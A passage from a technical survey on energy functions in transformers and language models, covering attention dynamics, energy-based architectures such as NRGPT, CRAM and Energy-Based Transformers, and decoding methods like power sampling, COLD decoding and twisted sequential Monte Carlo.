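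They also conjectured that if the eigenvalues of the value matrix are all different, real and positive, the tokens end up in two clusters at opposite points of the sphere. *Two-Clustering Regime of Token Dynamics in Causal Attention* (Nguyen, Do and colleagues, 2026) proved part of this conjecture and extended it to matrices that change over time, as they do between the layers of a real model.

### Recurrent attention near the edge of instability

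Tomihari and Karakida (2025), in *Recurrent Self-Attention Dynamics*, looked for less restrictive conditions under which attention has an energy. For a single head, they proved that the query-key product can have an antisymmetric part, as long as this part contributes nothing to the score between any two vectors in the space that the starting tokens span. The value matrix must equal the symmetric part, which must keep the tokens inside that space. This relaxes the original condition only slightly. If the tokens span the whole embedding space, the antisymmetric part has to be zero. A shorter prompt constrains the antisymmetric part less, but the same matrices have to work for every prompt.

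They also found an energy for several heads, but it requires the heads to work in orthogonal subspaces, so that no head can raise the energy that another lowers. This result leaves out normalisation.

Normalisation can itself stop oscillations from growing. Suppose a token starts at (1, 0), and each update moves it at right angles to its position by half its distance from the origin. The first update takes it to (1, 0.5), which is 1.12 units from the origin. Every update increases the distance by the same factor, so after ten updates the token is 3.05 units away. Normalising after each update returns the token to the unit circle, so it still rotates but stays at the same distance. Tomihari and Karakida proved that normalisation has this stabilising effect for a simple class of rotations. They also observed it in attention models trained on Sudoku, where normalisation reduced both the strength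 of the oscillating components and the largest Lyapunov exponent.

These models apply the same attention layer repeatedly and add the original input at every pass. Tomihari and Karakida trained them with 16 passes on Sudoku puzzles with 31 to 42 digits given, and also tested them on harder puzzles with 17 to 34. The most accurate models had a largest Lyapunov exponent of about 0.1 per pass. This is slightly unstable, since a small difference in the state grows about fivefold over 16 passes. Over thousands of passes, the state of a trained model kept jumping between two clusters instead of settling, and a tiny change to it grew exponentially.

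Exponents for image classification on the CIFAR-10 dataset followed the same pattern. On BabyLM, a small language dataset, a model with 96 million parameters had an exponent of 0.196. Its validation loss was 5.67, compared with 5.58 for a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters.

Attention models built to have an energy had negative exponents and lower accuracy on Sudoku. This comparison is weak because Tomihari and Karakida trained the other models for 100 passes through the data but these for only one, since training them longer was unstable. In a better test, they added a training penalty that pushed an ordinary model towards their multi-head energy conditions. Strengthening the penalty lowered both the exponent and the accuracy. A different penalty, which kept the updates stable by limiting only how strongly the weight matrices could stretch a vector, improved accuracy on these tasks.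 The models had no causal masks, position encoding or MLPs, so the results may not carry over to ordinary language models.

### Why a falling quantity is not enough

A defender of energy descriptions could point out that a language model passes through its layers only once, so its hidden states need not repeat. If they don't, one can define the energy of a state as the number of steps left in the computation, which falls at every step. This definition also works for the three-token cycle over any fixed period, if the state includes the time as well as the positions.

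Such an energy can't be used to predict a model's output, because two models with the same number of layers have the same energy at every layer, even if they give opposite answers. It also can't be used to predict the effect of changing a hidden state partway through inference.

A function of the hidden state alone can be just as uninformative. Suppose a model has 32 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers. Recording one token's path for each of 128 prompts gives 4,096 changes of state. Finding a vector w whose dot product with every change is −1 means solving 4,096 linear equations in 4,096 unknowns, which is possible if no change is a linear combination of the others. The function w·h, where h is the hidden state, then falls by exactly 1 at every layer on every prompt. The same calculation works for a model with random weights, so a function fitted to fall on these prompts is not evidence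 of how the model works.

An energy function adds information beyond the paths it is meant to explain if its formula comes from another source, such as the network's weights in Yang and colleagues' work. To do the same, a function fitted to those paths must keep decreasing on new prompts, and do so more reliably than one fitted to a randomly initialised model.

### What an approximate energy would have to predict

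Even if no exact energy exists, a quantity that usually falls may still be useful. One candidate is the pseudo-energy of AKOrN, a recurrent network that can use attention and whose units behave like coupled oscillators. This pseudo-energy is minus the sum of the dot products between each token's state and the signal it receives, which is the original input plus the attention output. Tomihari and Karakida report that AKOrN's designers found that the pseudo-energy tends to fall as the network runs, and that answers with lower pseudo-energy tend to be better.

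Tomihari and Karakida offer an explanation that does not need an energy landscape. They found that attention in a trained AKOrN acts almost like multiplication by a fixed matrix. Repeatedly multiplying a vector by a matrix and normalising the result turns the vector towards the directions that the matrix stretches most. For example, if M doubles the first coordinate and leaves the second unchanged, a vector x that starts halfway between the axes becomes proportional to (2, 1), then (4, 1). With x normalised at each step, −x·Mx falls from −1.5 to −1.8 to −1.94. In the trained network, the 2% of directions with the largest eigenvalues came to account for nearly 40% of the state's squared length.

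To be worth using, the pseudo-energy should therefore predict something this simpler account does not. For example, choosing among several runs by pseudo-energy might yield the correct answer more often than choosing by the model's confidence or by the state's alignment with the leading directions.

An approximate energy also needs a bound on its error. Bethencourt de León and Holm prove a bound of this kind for their model, in which attention weights lag behind their softmax values. While the token states move, the weights are not at the minimum of the free energy, but they stay within a bounded distance of it.

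For token states, the useful limit would be on how much the energy can rise. Suppose the rises during a run never add up to more than r, and the steps are too small to jump over a ridge. A state then cannot leave a hollow if its energy is more than r below the lowest point on the rim. Steering experiments could test this. If a push leaves the state inside the hollow and still that far below the rim, the model should end in the same hollow, whatever the direction of the push. To reach a different hollow, a push would have to raise the energy at least to within r of the rim, or carry the state over it.

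## Models built to descend an energy

Ordinary transformers do not meet the conditions for an energy, so some researchers build models that do. They hope to use the energy to measure progress during inference, decide when to stop, choose among several answers, and combine requirements by adding energies. In some of these models, the gradient of the energy acts as a transformer block. In others, a transformer computes the energy of a candidate answer, and gradient descent adjusts the answer to lower that energy.

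### One block and an energy for each token

Dehmamy, Hoover and colleagues (2025), in *NRGPT*, built a text generator that applies a single block repeatedly instead of stacking different layers. The same energy formula therefore applies at every step. Let xᵢ be the hidden state of token i and gᵢ its normalised version. With one head, the token's energy is

Eᵢ = −(1/β) log Σⱼ exp(β gᵢ·Pgⱼ) + M(gᵢ),

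where j runs over the tokens before i, P is the query-key product and M is an energy for the MLP. The block updates all the tokens at once by the rule

new xᵢ = xᵢ − η ∂Eᵢ/∂gᵢ,

where the step matrix η, which can be learned, sets the size and direction of the step.

The attention part of this step is η Σⱼ aᵢⱼPgⱼ, where the aᵢⱼ are the attention weights. A standard head adds Σⱼ aᵢⱼOᵀVgⱼ, so the two are equal if OᵀV = ηP. Because η is free, this is a weaker constraint than the one in causal energy minimization, although all heads must share one η up to a per-head scale factor. Each token lowers only its own energy, which does not depend on later tokens, so NRGPT can generate text from left to right, unlike the Energy Transformer.

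As with the causally masked tokens that Karagodin and colleagues studied, a token's energy can rise while earlier tokens move, but the tokens settle in order. The first token has no earlier tokens, so its energy falls at every sufficiently small step. Normalisation keeps g₁ within a bounded region, so the energy can't fall forever, and the token settles. After that, nothing can raise the second token's energy, so it falls until that token settles too, and so on through the text.

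This argument also needs a condition on η, because the rule takes the gradient with respect to gᵢ but changes xᵢ. Normalisation discards any change in the length of xᵢ, so only the part of the step that turns xᵢ affects the energy. Suppose a two-dimensional state starts at (1, 1), normalisation keeps its length at √2, and the energy is 2g₁ + g₂, which starts at 3. The gradient is (2, 1). If η is 0.1 times the identity, the state moves to (0.8, 0.9), which normalises to (0.94, 1.06), and the energy falls to 2.94. If η also triples the second coordinate of the step, the state moves to (0.8, 0.7), which normalises to (1.06, 0.93), and the energy rises to 3.06.

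Dehmamy and colleagues prove that η guarantees eventual descent if it is a positive multiple of the diagonal matrix of the normalisation's learned scales. In the example the scales are all 1, so η has to be a positive multiple of the identity. Without normalisation, it would be enough for the symmetric part of η to have no negative eigenvalues, so the matrix that triples one coordinate would be allowed.

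### What strict descent costs

The closest comparison for NRGPT is a recurrent GPT, which applies one ordinary transformer block repeatedly. On ListOps, a task made of nested sums, maxima and medians, the recurrent GPT reached 80% accuracy with about 23,000 parameters, while two versions of NRGPT needed about 24,000 and 30,000. When predicting the works of Shakespeare one character at a time, NRGPT matched the recurrent GPT's best validation loss across sizes, and its largest versions overfitted less.

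NRGPT did worse on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. The table compares models of nearly equal size.

| Model | Parameters | Validation loss | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT with 12 different layers | 124 million | 2.93 | 19 |
| Recurrent GPT, 6 steps | 126 million | 3.08 | 22 |
| NRGPT, 6 steps | 128 million | 3.30 | 27 |

Sharing one block worsens performance, and giving that block an energy worsens it further. Tuning may explain part of the further drop, since Dehmamy and colleagues found NRGPT more sensitive to its training settings. NRGPT also uses up to twice the computation per step of a recurrent GPT with the same number of parameters. It scored 29.3% on the multiple-choice test MMLU, compared with 28.0% for GPT. Both scores are close to the 25% expected from guessing, so they are weak evidence of ability.

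Dehmamy and colleagues report that the conditions for strict descent do not necessarily give the best-performing models. With η fixed to the identity, every token they tracked on ListOps had lower energy after 30 steps than at the start. But a 100-step model with an unconstrained η solved all the ListOps problems, and its tokens also settled, although no theorem guaranteed that they would. Training can apparently produce a stable model without requiring the energy to fall at every step.

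Early stopping is also unreliable in NRGPT. While earlier tokens are still moving, a token's energy may stop changing and then start again. Processing the tokens one at a time would solve this but lose the parallel computation that makes transformers fast to train.

A designer also has to choose which arrangements of tokens have low energy. *Hyperspherical Energy Transformer with Recurrent Depth* (Hu, Zou and Xu, 2025) introduces Hyper-SET, whose attention energy is low when tokens point in different directions within each head. This is meant to stop tokens from clustering as they do in the particle model. The MLP energy is low when tokens line up with learned directions. Each head uses a single matrix for queries, keys and values, and one block runs repeatedly with learned step sizes. Hu and colleagues report that Hyper-SET performs comparably to or better than a standard transformer on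 tasks such as Sudoku and filling in hidden parts of images, with fewer parameters. Energies that separate tokens and energies that gather them both lead to transformer-like layers, so we cannot tell from a layer's general form which energy, if any, a trained model lowers.

### Scoring a candidate for the next token

*Energy-Based Transformers are Scalable Learners and Thinkers* (Gladstone, Nanduru and colleagues, 2025) uses a transformer to score predictions instead of producing them directly. The transformer takes the context and a candidate prediction, and outputs a single number, the energy of the pair. For text, the candidate is a distribution over possible next tokens, so it can change gradually. The candidate starts out random, and each step moves it down the gradient of the energy. Training compares the final candidate with the token that came next, and adjusts the weights so that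 descent ends closer to that token.

This energy is defined over predictions, whereas NRGPT's is over hidden states. Descending it takes a lot of compute, because each step needs a forward and a backward pass through the whole transformer. Training also has to differentiate through the descent steps, which requires second derivatives.

In return, the energy-based model's loss fell up to 35% faster than a standard transformer's as Gladstone and colleagues increased the data, batch size or depth, but only slightly faster as they increased parameters or total computation. In one comparison with identical training setups, the energy-based model was worse on its training distribution, with a perplexity of 33.4 against 31.4 for the standard one. It did better on three of four other datasets, including GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where it scored 43.3 against 49.6. Gladstone and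 colleagues expect their approach to outperform standard transformers at the scale of leading language models, but this is a long extrapolation, because their largest models had 800 million parameters and they put leading models at about 1,000 times that size.

The model can also use more computation on one token by taking more descent steps, or by starting from several random candidates and keeping the one that ends with the lowest energy. On a bracket-matching dataset unlike the training text, extra steps lowered perplexity by 7.2%, and the two methods together lowered it by 18.7%. These gains depended on training with random step sizes. Without them, extra steps made perplexity slightly worse, and the two methods together lowered it by only 0.2%. The landscape is only useful in regions that training has shaped, and varying the step size lets training reach more of them.

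The standard transformer showed no such gain because it had no way to use extra computation on a single token. Larger language models can write out intermediate reasoning instead, but the models in these experiments were too small to benefit from that. Gladstone and colleagues also report that poor choices of step size or number of steps often made training unstable, and that their models struggle when many different answers are good. They suggest that the second problem arises because training favours a landscape with one hollow around the correct answer.

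### One energy with four uses

Sudoku is a simpler test of whether low energy means a good answer, because each puzzle has one solution that is easy to check. In *Energy-Based Reasoners*, Chen, Gladstone and colleagues (2026) trained a small transformer to compute an energy E(z; x), where x is the puzzle and z is a hidden state that represents the current attempt. The model can decode z into a completed grid at any point.

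Chen and colleagues use the value of this function to score an attempt and its gradient to refine the attempt, through noisy steps of the form z − α∇E, where α is the step size. A run stops when the length of the gradient falls below 0.2. When several runs start from different random states, the model selects the answer with the lowest energy.

On Sudoku-Extreme, a collection of hard puzzles, a model with 1.8 million parameters solved 99.4% of the puzzles with one run each and 99.9% with five. The stopping rule cut computation by a factor of 10.8 at the same accuracy. Choosing among the runs by energy worked better than choosing the one that had settled most completely, and nearly as well as choosing by the true solution. The next-best model in the comparison, EqR, reached 99.8% and needed 345 times as much computation. Much of that factor comes from EqR's 128 runs per puzzle.

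To test whether descent itself mattered, Chen and colleagues replaced the gradient step with a directly learned update. Accuracy with one run fell from 99.0% to 60.1%. The drop probably overstates the benefit of descent, because they kept a training setup designed for it, and TRM, a larger looped model with its own training method, reaches 87.4% without an energy. Descent was also not sufficient on its own, since accuracy fell to 45.3% without a training term that encourages runs with correct answers to settle and discourages runs with wrong answers from settling.

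### Hopfield and Tank's energy, learned from examples

A model with a much simpler energy does even better on these puzzles. In 1985 Hopfield and David Tank showed how to set a network's weights by hand so that its low-energy states represent solutions to problems such as finding a short route through several cities. In *Classical Energies Learn to Reason 1,000× Faster than Looped Models*, Hoover, Blayney and Whittington (2026) introduce CRAM, a model that learns such weights from solved puzzles.

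For each cell i, CRAM keeps a list pᵢ of probabilities for the possible values. Its energy is

E(p) = (1/β) Σᵢ pᵢ·log pᵢ + ½ Σᵢ Σⱼ pᵢ·Kᵢⱼpⱼ + Σᵢ Bᵢ·pᵢ,

where the double sum leaves out i = j. The matrix Kᵢⱼ holds a cost for every pair of values in cells i and j, and Bᵢ holds a cost for each value in cell i alone. The first term favours spreading the probabilities out, as in the free energy that softmax minimises. It disappears once each cell has a definite value, and the energy is then just the sum of the costs. For Sudoku, a cost of 1 for each pair of equal digits in the same row, column or box makes the energy equal to the number of clashes, which is zero only for a solution.

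Training makes each digit in a solved grid more probable given all the other digits. This only requires comparing the solution with grids that differ from it in one cell, so training does not need to run a search or differentiate through one. Two cells in the same row, column or box never hold the same digit, so training raises the penalty for a match. Other pairs of cells have no such rule, and regularization that discourages nonzero weights keeps their penalties at zero. In every training run, CRAM learned positive penalties for equal digits on exactly the 810 pairs of cells that the rules constrain.

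To solve a new puzzle, CRAM fixes the clues and fills the other cells at random. It then updates one cell at a time, much like a Boltzmann machine, favouring cells with high costs. At β = 2, a digit with no clashes is about seven times as likely to be chosen as one with a single clash. CRAM runs four such attempts in parallel and stops when one reaches an energy no more than a small tolerance above the highest energy of any training solution.

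CRAM solved 99.996% of the test puzzles after 42 milliseconds of training on one GPU. Hoover and colleagues retrained seven looped models, which took between 1.2 and 9 hours each. The most accurate, TRMP, solved 99.87%. The energy-based reasoner solved 99.85% with about a fourteenth of TRMP's computation, and CRAM reached that accuracy with 282 times less computation than the energy-based reasoner. In about 1.24 million searches, CRAM never stopped at a wrong grid, and only 51 searches ran out of time. When the energy-based reasoner's rule stopped a run, the grid was wrong 0.21% of the time. CRAM's threshold is more reliable because any broken puzzle rule adds a definite penalty, whereas a small gradient shows only that a run has settled.

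Low energy does not always indicate a correct answer, even in CRAM. Hoover and colleagues also tested it on mazes, where the model must mark the cells on the path between two points. An empty board had lower energy than the correct path in every maze they used for development, so selecting the lowest-energy board would give the wrong answer. CRAM still solved all 1,000 test mazes, because it starts with every open cell marked and removes dead ends until no single change lowers the energy, which leads it to the local minimum at the correct path. The gradient rule of Chen and colleagues fails on these mazes because the gradient stays large even at correct solutions.

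Hoover and colleagues also set CRAM's weights by hand. One weight value was enough to solve every test Sudoku, and three were enough for every maze. They therefore warn that high scores on these puzzles show only that a model has learned a few rules about pairs of cells, and do not indicate whether looped reasoning will scale to harder tasks. The warning also applies to CRAM, which needed a task-specific extension to solve nearly all of a harder set of mazes. The answers to those mazes depend on quantities that the board does not show, such as each cell's distance from the goal.

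### Adding energies

Composition is easier to see in images. If two energies define Boltzmann distributions at the same temperature, their sum defines a distribution proportional to the product of those distributions. Suppose an energy for "dog" assigns 1 to a picture of a dog in a field, 1 to a dog indoors and 5 to an empty field, and an energy for "field" assigns the same pictures 1, 5 and 1. The sums are 2, 6 and 6. At a temperature of 1, the dog in a field is about 55 times as probable as either of the others.

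*Scaling Transformer Energy-based Models For High Quality Image Synthesis* (Lee, Gladstone and Du, 2026) describes a transformer, TEM, trained to give low energy to real images and high energy to images produced by its own sampler. To generate an image, the sampler starts from random noise and takes noisy gradient steps, usually 60. Summing the energies for two classes produced scenes such as a border collie in a field of rapeseed, without retraining.

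Composition became much less accurate as the number of requirements grew. In a test with simple objects at chosen positions, TEM succeeded 95.6% of the time with one object, 76.6% with two and 27.4% with three. If each object succeeded or failed independently, the rate for three would be about 87%. An earlier method that composes diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, did worse in each case, at 86.3%, 59.8% and 26.2%. Adding energies also double-counts anything they have in common, so if two energies both favour sharp photographs, their sum favours them more strongly than either does alone.

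The largest TEM, with 609 million parameters, scored 3.82 on a standard measure of the distance between generated and real images, where lower is better. This beat comparable diffusion models without guidance, a technique that strengthens the influence of the requested class. With guidance, the best of those models scores 1.42. Running TEM's sampler for more than 60 steps made individual images sharper but reduced their variety, so further refinement does not always help when the goal is to sample from a distribution. Lee and colleagues identify the computation required for repeated sampling, in both training and use, as the model's main limitation.

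### Which handles carry over to language models

Energies provide all four hoped-for handles in at least one model, but most of the clear demonstrations come from small models or tasks other than language.

| Handle | Clearest demonstration | Parameters | A case where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress measure | Correct Sudoku runs reach lower energy than wrong ones in the model of Chen and colleagues | 1.8 million | A token's energy in NRGPT can rise while earlier tokens move |
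| Stopping rule | CRAM never stops at a wrong Sudoku grid | 7,700 | The gradient rule does not work on mazes |
| Selection | The lowest-energy run is nearly always the best choice in Sudoku | 1.8 million | The empty maze has lower energy than the solution |
| Composition | TEM combines two image classes | 609 million | Scenes with three objects usually fail |

The best evidence in language modeling is that Gladstone and colleagues improved perplexity with extra steps and selection. This result suggests that an energy can help a language model predict text, but it does not yet show that the energy distinguishes a true answer from a fluent false one.

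These methods do not transfer to an ordinary language model, because it was not trained to have the energy they use. For example, a small update between its layers does not indicate that the answer is right. Existing models also cannot be fine-tuned into Energy-Based Transformers because the architecture is incompatible, so Gladstone and colleagues had to train theirs from scratch.

Selecting among a model's answers by their energy is the easiest way to steer it from outside, since the model itself doesn't have to descend anything. *Energy-guided Recursive Model* (Zhao and Tang, 2026) uses explicit Hopfield energies to choose among the answers of a looped reasoner. According to Chen and colleagues, these energies come from the known rules of each task. Most questions people ask a language model, unlike Sudoku, have no complete list of such rules.

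An ordinary transformer can also be trained so that a quantity falls through its layers. *A Constrained Optimization Perspective of Unrolled Transformers* tests this on RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, using film review classification. With normal training, the classification loss stayed high until the last few of the 24 layers, with a spike at layer 19. When training also required each layer to reduce the average loss, the loss fell much more steadily, and the model became more robust to noise in its inputs, with similar accuracy on clean text. But computing this loss requires the correct label, so for a new review it can't be used to decide when to stop or which answer to choose.

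## The energy of a whole text, and why generation is not descent

Every text a transformer writes has an energy, even if the model is untrained and whether or not its hidden states have an energy. This sequence energy is the negative log-probability of the whole text, including the end-of-text marker. The definition doesn't settle whether the model's generation method produces the lowest-energy texts, or whether those texts are any good.

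Suppose a model generates only two-token texts. The first token is A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4. After A, each of ten continuations has probability 0.1. After B, one continuation has probability 0.9 and another has probability 0.1.

| Text | How many | Probability of each | Energy of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and any continuation | 10 | 0.06 | 2.81 |
| B and its likely continuation | 1 | 0.36 | 1.02 |
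| B and its unlikely continuation | 1 | 0.04 | 3.22 |

### How next-token scores account for the future

An energy-based model of text gives every complete text x the Boltzmann probability exp(−E(x))/Z. Writing with such a model from left to right starts with finding the probability of each first token, which requires summing exp(−E) over all the texts that begin with that token. In the example, the sum is 10 × 0.06 = 0.6 for A and 0.36 + 0.04 = 0.4 for B, so the energies in the table are enough to recover the next-token probabilities.

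Blondel and colleagues turn this calculation into an exact correspondence. Suppose that minus the energy is a sum of rewards r(s, v), one for each token v added to the text s so far. (Any energy can take this form, if necessary by putting the whole reward on the end marker.) The score that goes into the softmax for the next token is then

q(s, v) = r(s, v) + V(sv),

where sv is the text with v added. V(sv) is the log of the sum of exp(q) over all the tokens that could follow, and is zero after the end marker. It measures the value of the future that v opens up. Like the log-sum-exp terms in earlier sections, it is minus a free energy, so it is high if a text has very good continuations or if it has many reasonable ones. A scores higher than B because it has more continuations, although B leads to the best single text.

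Converting q into r takes one subtraction per token once the scores are known. Converting r into q requires summing over every possible continuation, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ texts of 100 tokens. A next-token model avoids this sum by learning its result, so Dai and Du describe it as a sampler in which a network replaces the intractable sums over future text. *Autoregressive Modeling with Lookahead Attention* (2023) compares the two kinds of model to two kinds of grammar. Optimality Theory, which replaced step-by-step procedures for building a sentence, directly describes what makes the result good, much as an energy does.

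Training on example texts does not require the conversion either. Blondel and colleagues prove that the usual next-token loss and the loss of an energy-based model have the same minimum if both models are flexible enough to fit any function. They checked this with language models small enough for a computer to calculate Z exactly, and the two losses stayed close throughout training.

This bears on a dispute about planning. Bachmann and Nagarajan argued in 2024 that next-token training fails to pass information about the future back to earlier choices. Blondel and colleagues reply that a model at the minimum of the loss takes every possible continuation into account, so failures to plan must come from not reaching that minimum. But a real model has to work out V from the earlier text alone, which may be very hard. Their error bound is also loose for long texts. If every score is within ε of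 its correct value, the relative entropy between the two distributions over texts of up to T tokens is at most 2Tε. For 500 tokens and an error of 0.01, this limit is 10, which allows the distributions to be very different.

### Sampling and greedy choice

As a model writes, the energy of the text so far never falls, because each new token adds minus the log of its probability, which can't be negative. In the example, writing A adds 0.51 and its continuation adds another 2.30. One could count only finished texts as states, but then a single run of the model visits just one state, and there is no sequence of updates that could be a descent. (Asking a model to rewrite its own output again and again does produce a sequence of finished texts, but nothing requires their energy to fall.)

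Ordinary sampling returns the lowest-energy text 36% of the time and one of the A texts 60% of the time, as a correct sampler should.

Greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token, looks more like descent. In this example it picks A and ends at an energy of 2.81, above the minimum of 1.02. *Beyond Tokens* (2026) explains that greedy search can miss high-probability words that come only after a lower-probability one. Beam search reduces this problem by keeping several of the best partial texts at each step. A beam of two would keep both A and B and find the minimum, but a longer text may need a much larger beam.

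Lowering the temperature one token at a time, as is standard, does not fix this. At an inverse temperature of β = 2, each next-token probability is squared and rescaled. The probability of A rises from 0.60 to 0.69, and the probability of the lowest-energy text falls from 0.36 to 0.30. Squaring and rescaling the probabilities of whole texts instead raises the lowest-energy text's probability to 0.78. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, call it a common misconception that the two procedures are the same. The token-by-token procedure sums the probabilities of all possible continuations and then raises the sum to a power, whereas the whole-text procedure raises each continuation's probability to that power before summing.

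### Why the lowest-energy text is often bad

*On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors* (2019) found that machine translation often benefits when the search misses the lowest-energy translation, which is the model's most probable output. The paper introduced a search that is guaranteed to find this translation. Because energy never falls as a text grows, the search can drop any partial translation whose energy already exceeds that of the best complete one found so far. Beam search had missed the most probable translation for more than half of the sentences, and the most probable translation was often empty.

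Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, extended this search to language models with 7 billion parameters and ran it on 1,000 instructions. With Meta's LLaMA, which was not trained to follow instructions, the lowest-energy response was empty for 70.7% of the instructions. It was empty for 16% with Alpaca and 7.7% with Guanaco, two versions of LLaMA that were trained to follow instructions. Some other lowest-energy responses repeated all or part of the prompt. LLaMA's non-empty ones were mostly answers to factual questions that have a single correct answer.

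These models are old and small, but Yoshida and colleagues' explanation also applies to a perfectly trained model. Suppose that a scientific paper has 2¹⁰⁰ equally good abstracts, so that each has a probability of about 10⁻³⁰. If one training example in a trillion is instead one of ten equally likely bad texts, each bad text has a probability of 10⁻¹³. All ten have lower energy than any good abstract, although a sampler would almost never produce them. Similarly, the probability of a good answer to an open-ended question is split among a huge number of texts, so the single empty response can have lower energy than any of them.

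Other kinds of noise have the opposite effect. If a model misspells each word of a 100-word story with probability 0.1, a sample contains ten errors on average, and only about one sample in 38,000 has none. But the lowest-energy version of any such story has no errors, because each word is more likely to be right than wrong. So low energy does not in itself make a text bad. When Yoshida and colleagues searched for the lowest-energy translation of a fixed length, up to 12 tokens, the results were nearly always fluent as long as the length allowed a complete sentence.

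Repetitive text can also have low energy. *DharmaOCR* (2026) describes how the probability of a repeated phrase can grow with each occurrence until the model is stuck in a loop. If each token of a ten-token phrase has reached a probability of 0.99, another repetition adds only 0.1 to the energy, while ten tokens of ordinary text, at a probability of 0.1 each, add 23.

The problem persists in current systems. *Solving LLM Repetition Problem in Production* (2025) reports that greedy decoding is particularly prone to repetition because it can't explore other paths. According to *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026), systems for conversation and creative writing have largely abandoned beam search because the most probable text tends to be short, bland or repetitive.

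### Lowering the temperature of whole texts

Moderately low energy can help on problems with a definite answer. Karan and Du sample from the power distribution, which is proportional to p(x)^β, or exp(−βE(x)). Their program writes a block of 192 tokens, then tries to revise the text ten times before adding the next block. For each revision, it picks a random position, rewrites everything from there on, and accepts or rejects the new version at random. The probability of acceptance depends only on the ratio of the two versions' probabilities, corrected for how likely the program was to propose each one, so Z cancels.

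On MATH500, a set of competition problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reached an accuracy of 49.6% with ordinary sampling, 69.0% with a low temperature at each token, and 74.8% with power sampling at β = 4. A version of the model trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, reached 78.5%. Power sampling needed no training, but it generated almost nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. Lowering the temperature at each token achieved most of the same gain with less computation. Power sampling was most accurate at an intermediate value, β = 4, as one would expect if the lowest-energy texts are not the best.

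Random revisions rarely change an early decision, such as which method of proof to use. Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu's *Reasoning with Sampling* (2026) therefore restarts more often at positions where the model's uncertainty about the next token has just risen. In their tests with the same model, this raised accuracy on MATH500 from 73.1% to 79.0%. Other researchers look for samplers that need less computation. *Power-SMC* (2026) extends several partial texts in parallel, and *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) approximates the next-token probabilities of the power distribution directly.

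The method does not always help. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) ran Karan and Du's method with Qwen3-4B-Base on AIME, a harder mathematics competition. On 30 problems from 2025, accuracy was 13.75%, compared with 13.33% for greedy decoding. On 90 earlier problems, it was 10.0%, compared with 11.1%. The share of responses that ended in repetition rose from 6.7% to 13.1%, and the share without a final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4%. Zhou and colleagues found gains on the 2026 AIME problems, but with other models and their improved sampler. The results are probably mixed because low energy identifies correct reasoning only when the model already gives that reasoning a high probability.

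### Adding terms to the energy

To control more than a text's probability, one can add a term for whatever else matters. Let r(x) now be a reward for the complete text x, such as a score for politeness, and let b be a positive number that sets how much the reward counts. The tilted distribution is

π(x) = p(x) exp(r(x)/b) / Z.

Its energy is the sequence energy minus r(x)/b. The smaller b is, the more the reward matters. In the two-token example, suppose that one of the ten A texts has a reward of 1 and all other texts have 0. The probability of that text rises from 0.06 to 0.32 at b = 0.5, and to 0.90 at b = 0.2. (The power distribution is the special case in which the reward is the text's own log-probability and 1/b = β − 1.)

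The same distribution is the ideal result of a common way to train language models. The trainer wants a new distribution q that earns a high reward without moving far from the base model p, and so maximises

J(q) = Σ q(x) r(x) − b Σ q(x) log(q(x)/p(x)).

The second sum is the relative entropy of q to p, which is the penalty for moving q away from p. J is the negative of a free energy over whole texts, in which text x has the score r(x) + b log p(x) and b is the temperature. The earlier proof for attention weights therefore applies here, and J is highest only when q = π.

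Blondel and colleagues therefore describe reward training as distilling an energy-based model into a next-token model. The formula for the best distribution is known before training starts, but nobody can sample from it directly, because both Z and the next-token probabilities require sums over all texts. Training produces a model that is easy to sample from but only approximates π. One can also leave the model's weights unchanged and use extra computation during sampling, which controls the text without modifying the hidden states.

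### COLD decoding in steps

COLD decoding, which Qin, Welleck and colleagues (2022), in *COLD Decoding*, introduced, builds its energy from several weighted constraints, like Harmonic Grammar. One task was to write a sentence that bridges the beginning and end of a short story, using GPT-2 XL, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. The method works as follows:

1. Write the energy as a weighted sum of penalties. These cover poor fluency after the opening, poor fluency when read backwards from the ending, a low probability of the ending given the new sentence, and missing keywords.
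2. Replace each token of the new sentence with a list of scores for the whole vocabulary, starting from the scores of a greedy attempt. Tokens are discrete and have no gradient, but these scores do.
3. Update the scores with 2,000 steps of Langevin dynamics on the energy, and reduce the noise as the run goes on.
4. Turn the scores back into words from left to right. At each position, let the language model list its most probable tokens, add any keywords to the list, and choose the token with the highest score.
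5. Repeat to get several sentences, and select the best.

In this method, unlike ordinary generation, every position can change at every step, so the ending of the story can influence the words before it. Human raters scored the resulting stories slightly higher for overall coherence, at 2.96 out of 5, compared with 2.87 for the best earlier method of this kind and 2.70 for GPT-2 XL without access to the ending. In another task, writing a sentence that contains given words, COLD included 94.5% of the words, compared with 91.0% for a specialised beam search. But raters judged its sentences less fluent, at 2.07 out of 3 compared with 2.53 for the beam search.

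On a related task, rewriting a single sentence of a story, one sample took about 34 seconds on a GPU. The method also does not sample exactly from its target, because it stops after 2,000 steps and because turning scores into words changes the distribution again. Du, Amini and colleagues (2023) show in *Principled Gradient-based Markov Chain Monte Carlo for Text Generation* that earlier gradient-based text samplers all fail to sample correctly from their target distributions. Their own samplers converge to the correct distribution given enough steps, and produced more fluent text that also met the constraints better.

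### Steering partial texts towards a reward

Twisted sequential Monte Carlo still generates text from left to right. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, extend many partial texts in parallel. After each token, the program uses a learned function called a twist to estimate how promising each partial text is, then copies the promising ones and drops others.

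The ideal twist is the average of exp(r/b) over all the ways the base model might finish the text. In the two-token example with b = 0.5, it is 0.1 × e² + 0.9 × 1 = 1.64 after A and 1 after B. Multiplying by the base probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 and rescaling gives A a probability of 0.71, exactly its probability under the tilted distribution. Like V in the correspondence of Blondel and colleagues, the twist turns a reward for the finished text into guidance for the next token.

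In practice, the twist is only an estimate, but the last step weights the finished texts by their actual rewards, which corrects for errors in the twist if there are enough texts. Zhao and colleagues used the method to write reviews with a chosen sentiment, fill in missing text and find undesirable outputs of a model so that developers can train against them. They also derived upper and lower bounds on log Z, and the gap between them limits how far the sampler can be from its target. Computing the upper bound requires at least one exact sample from the target, which is available only for some tasks.

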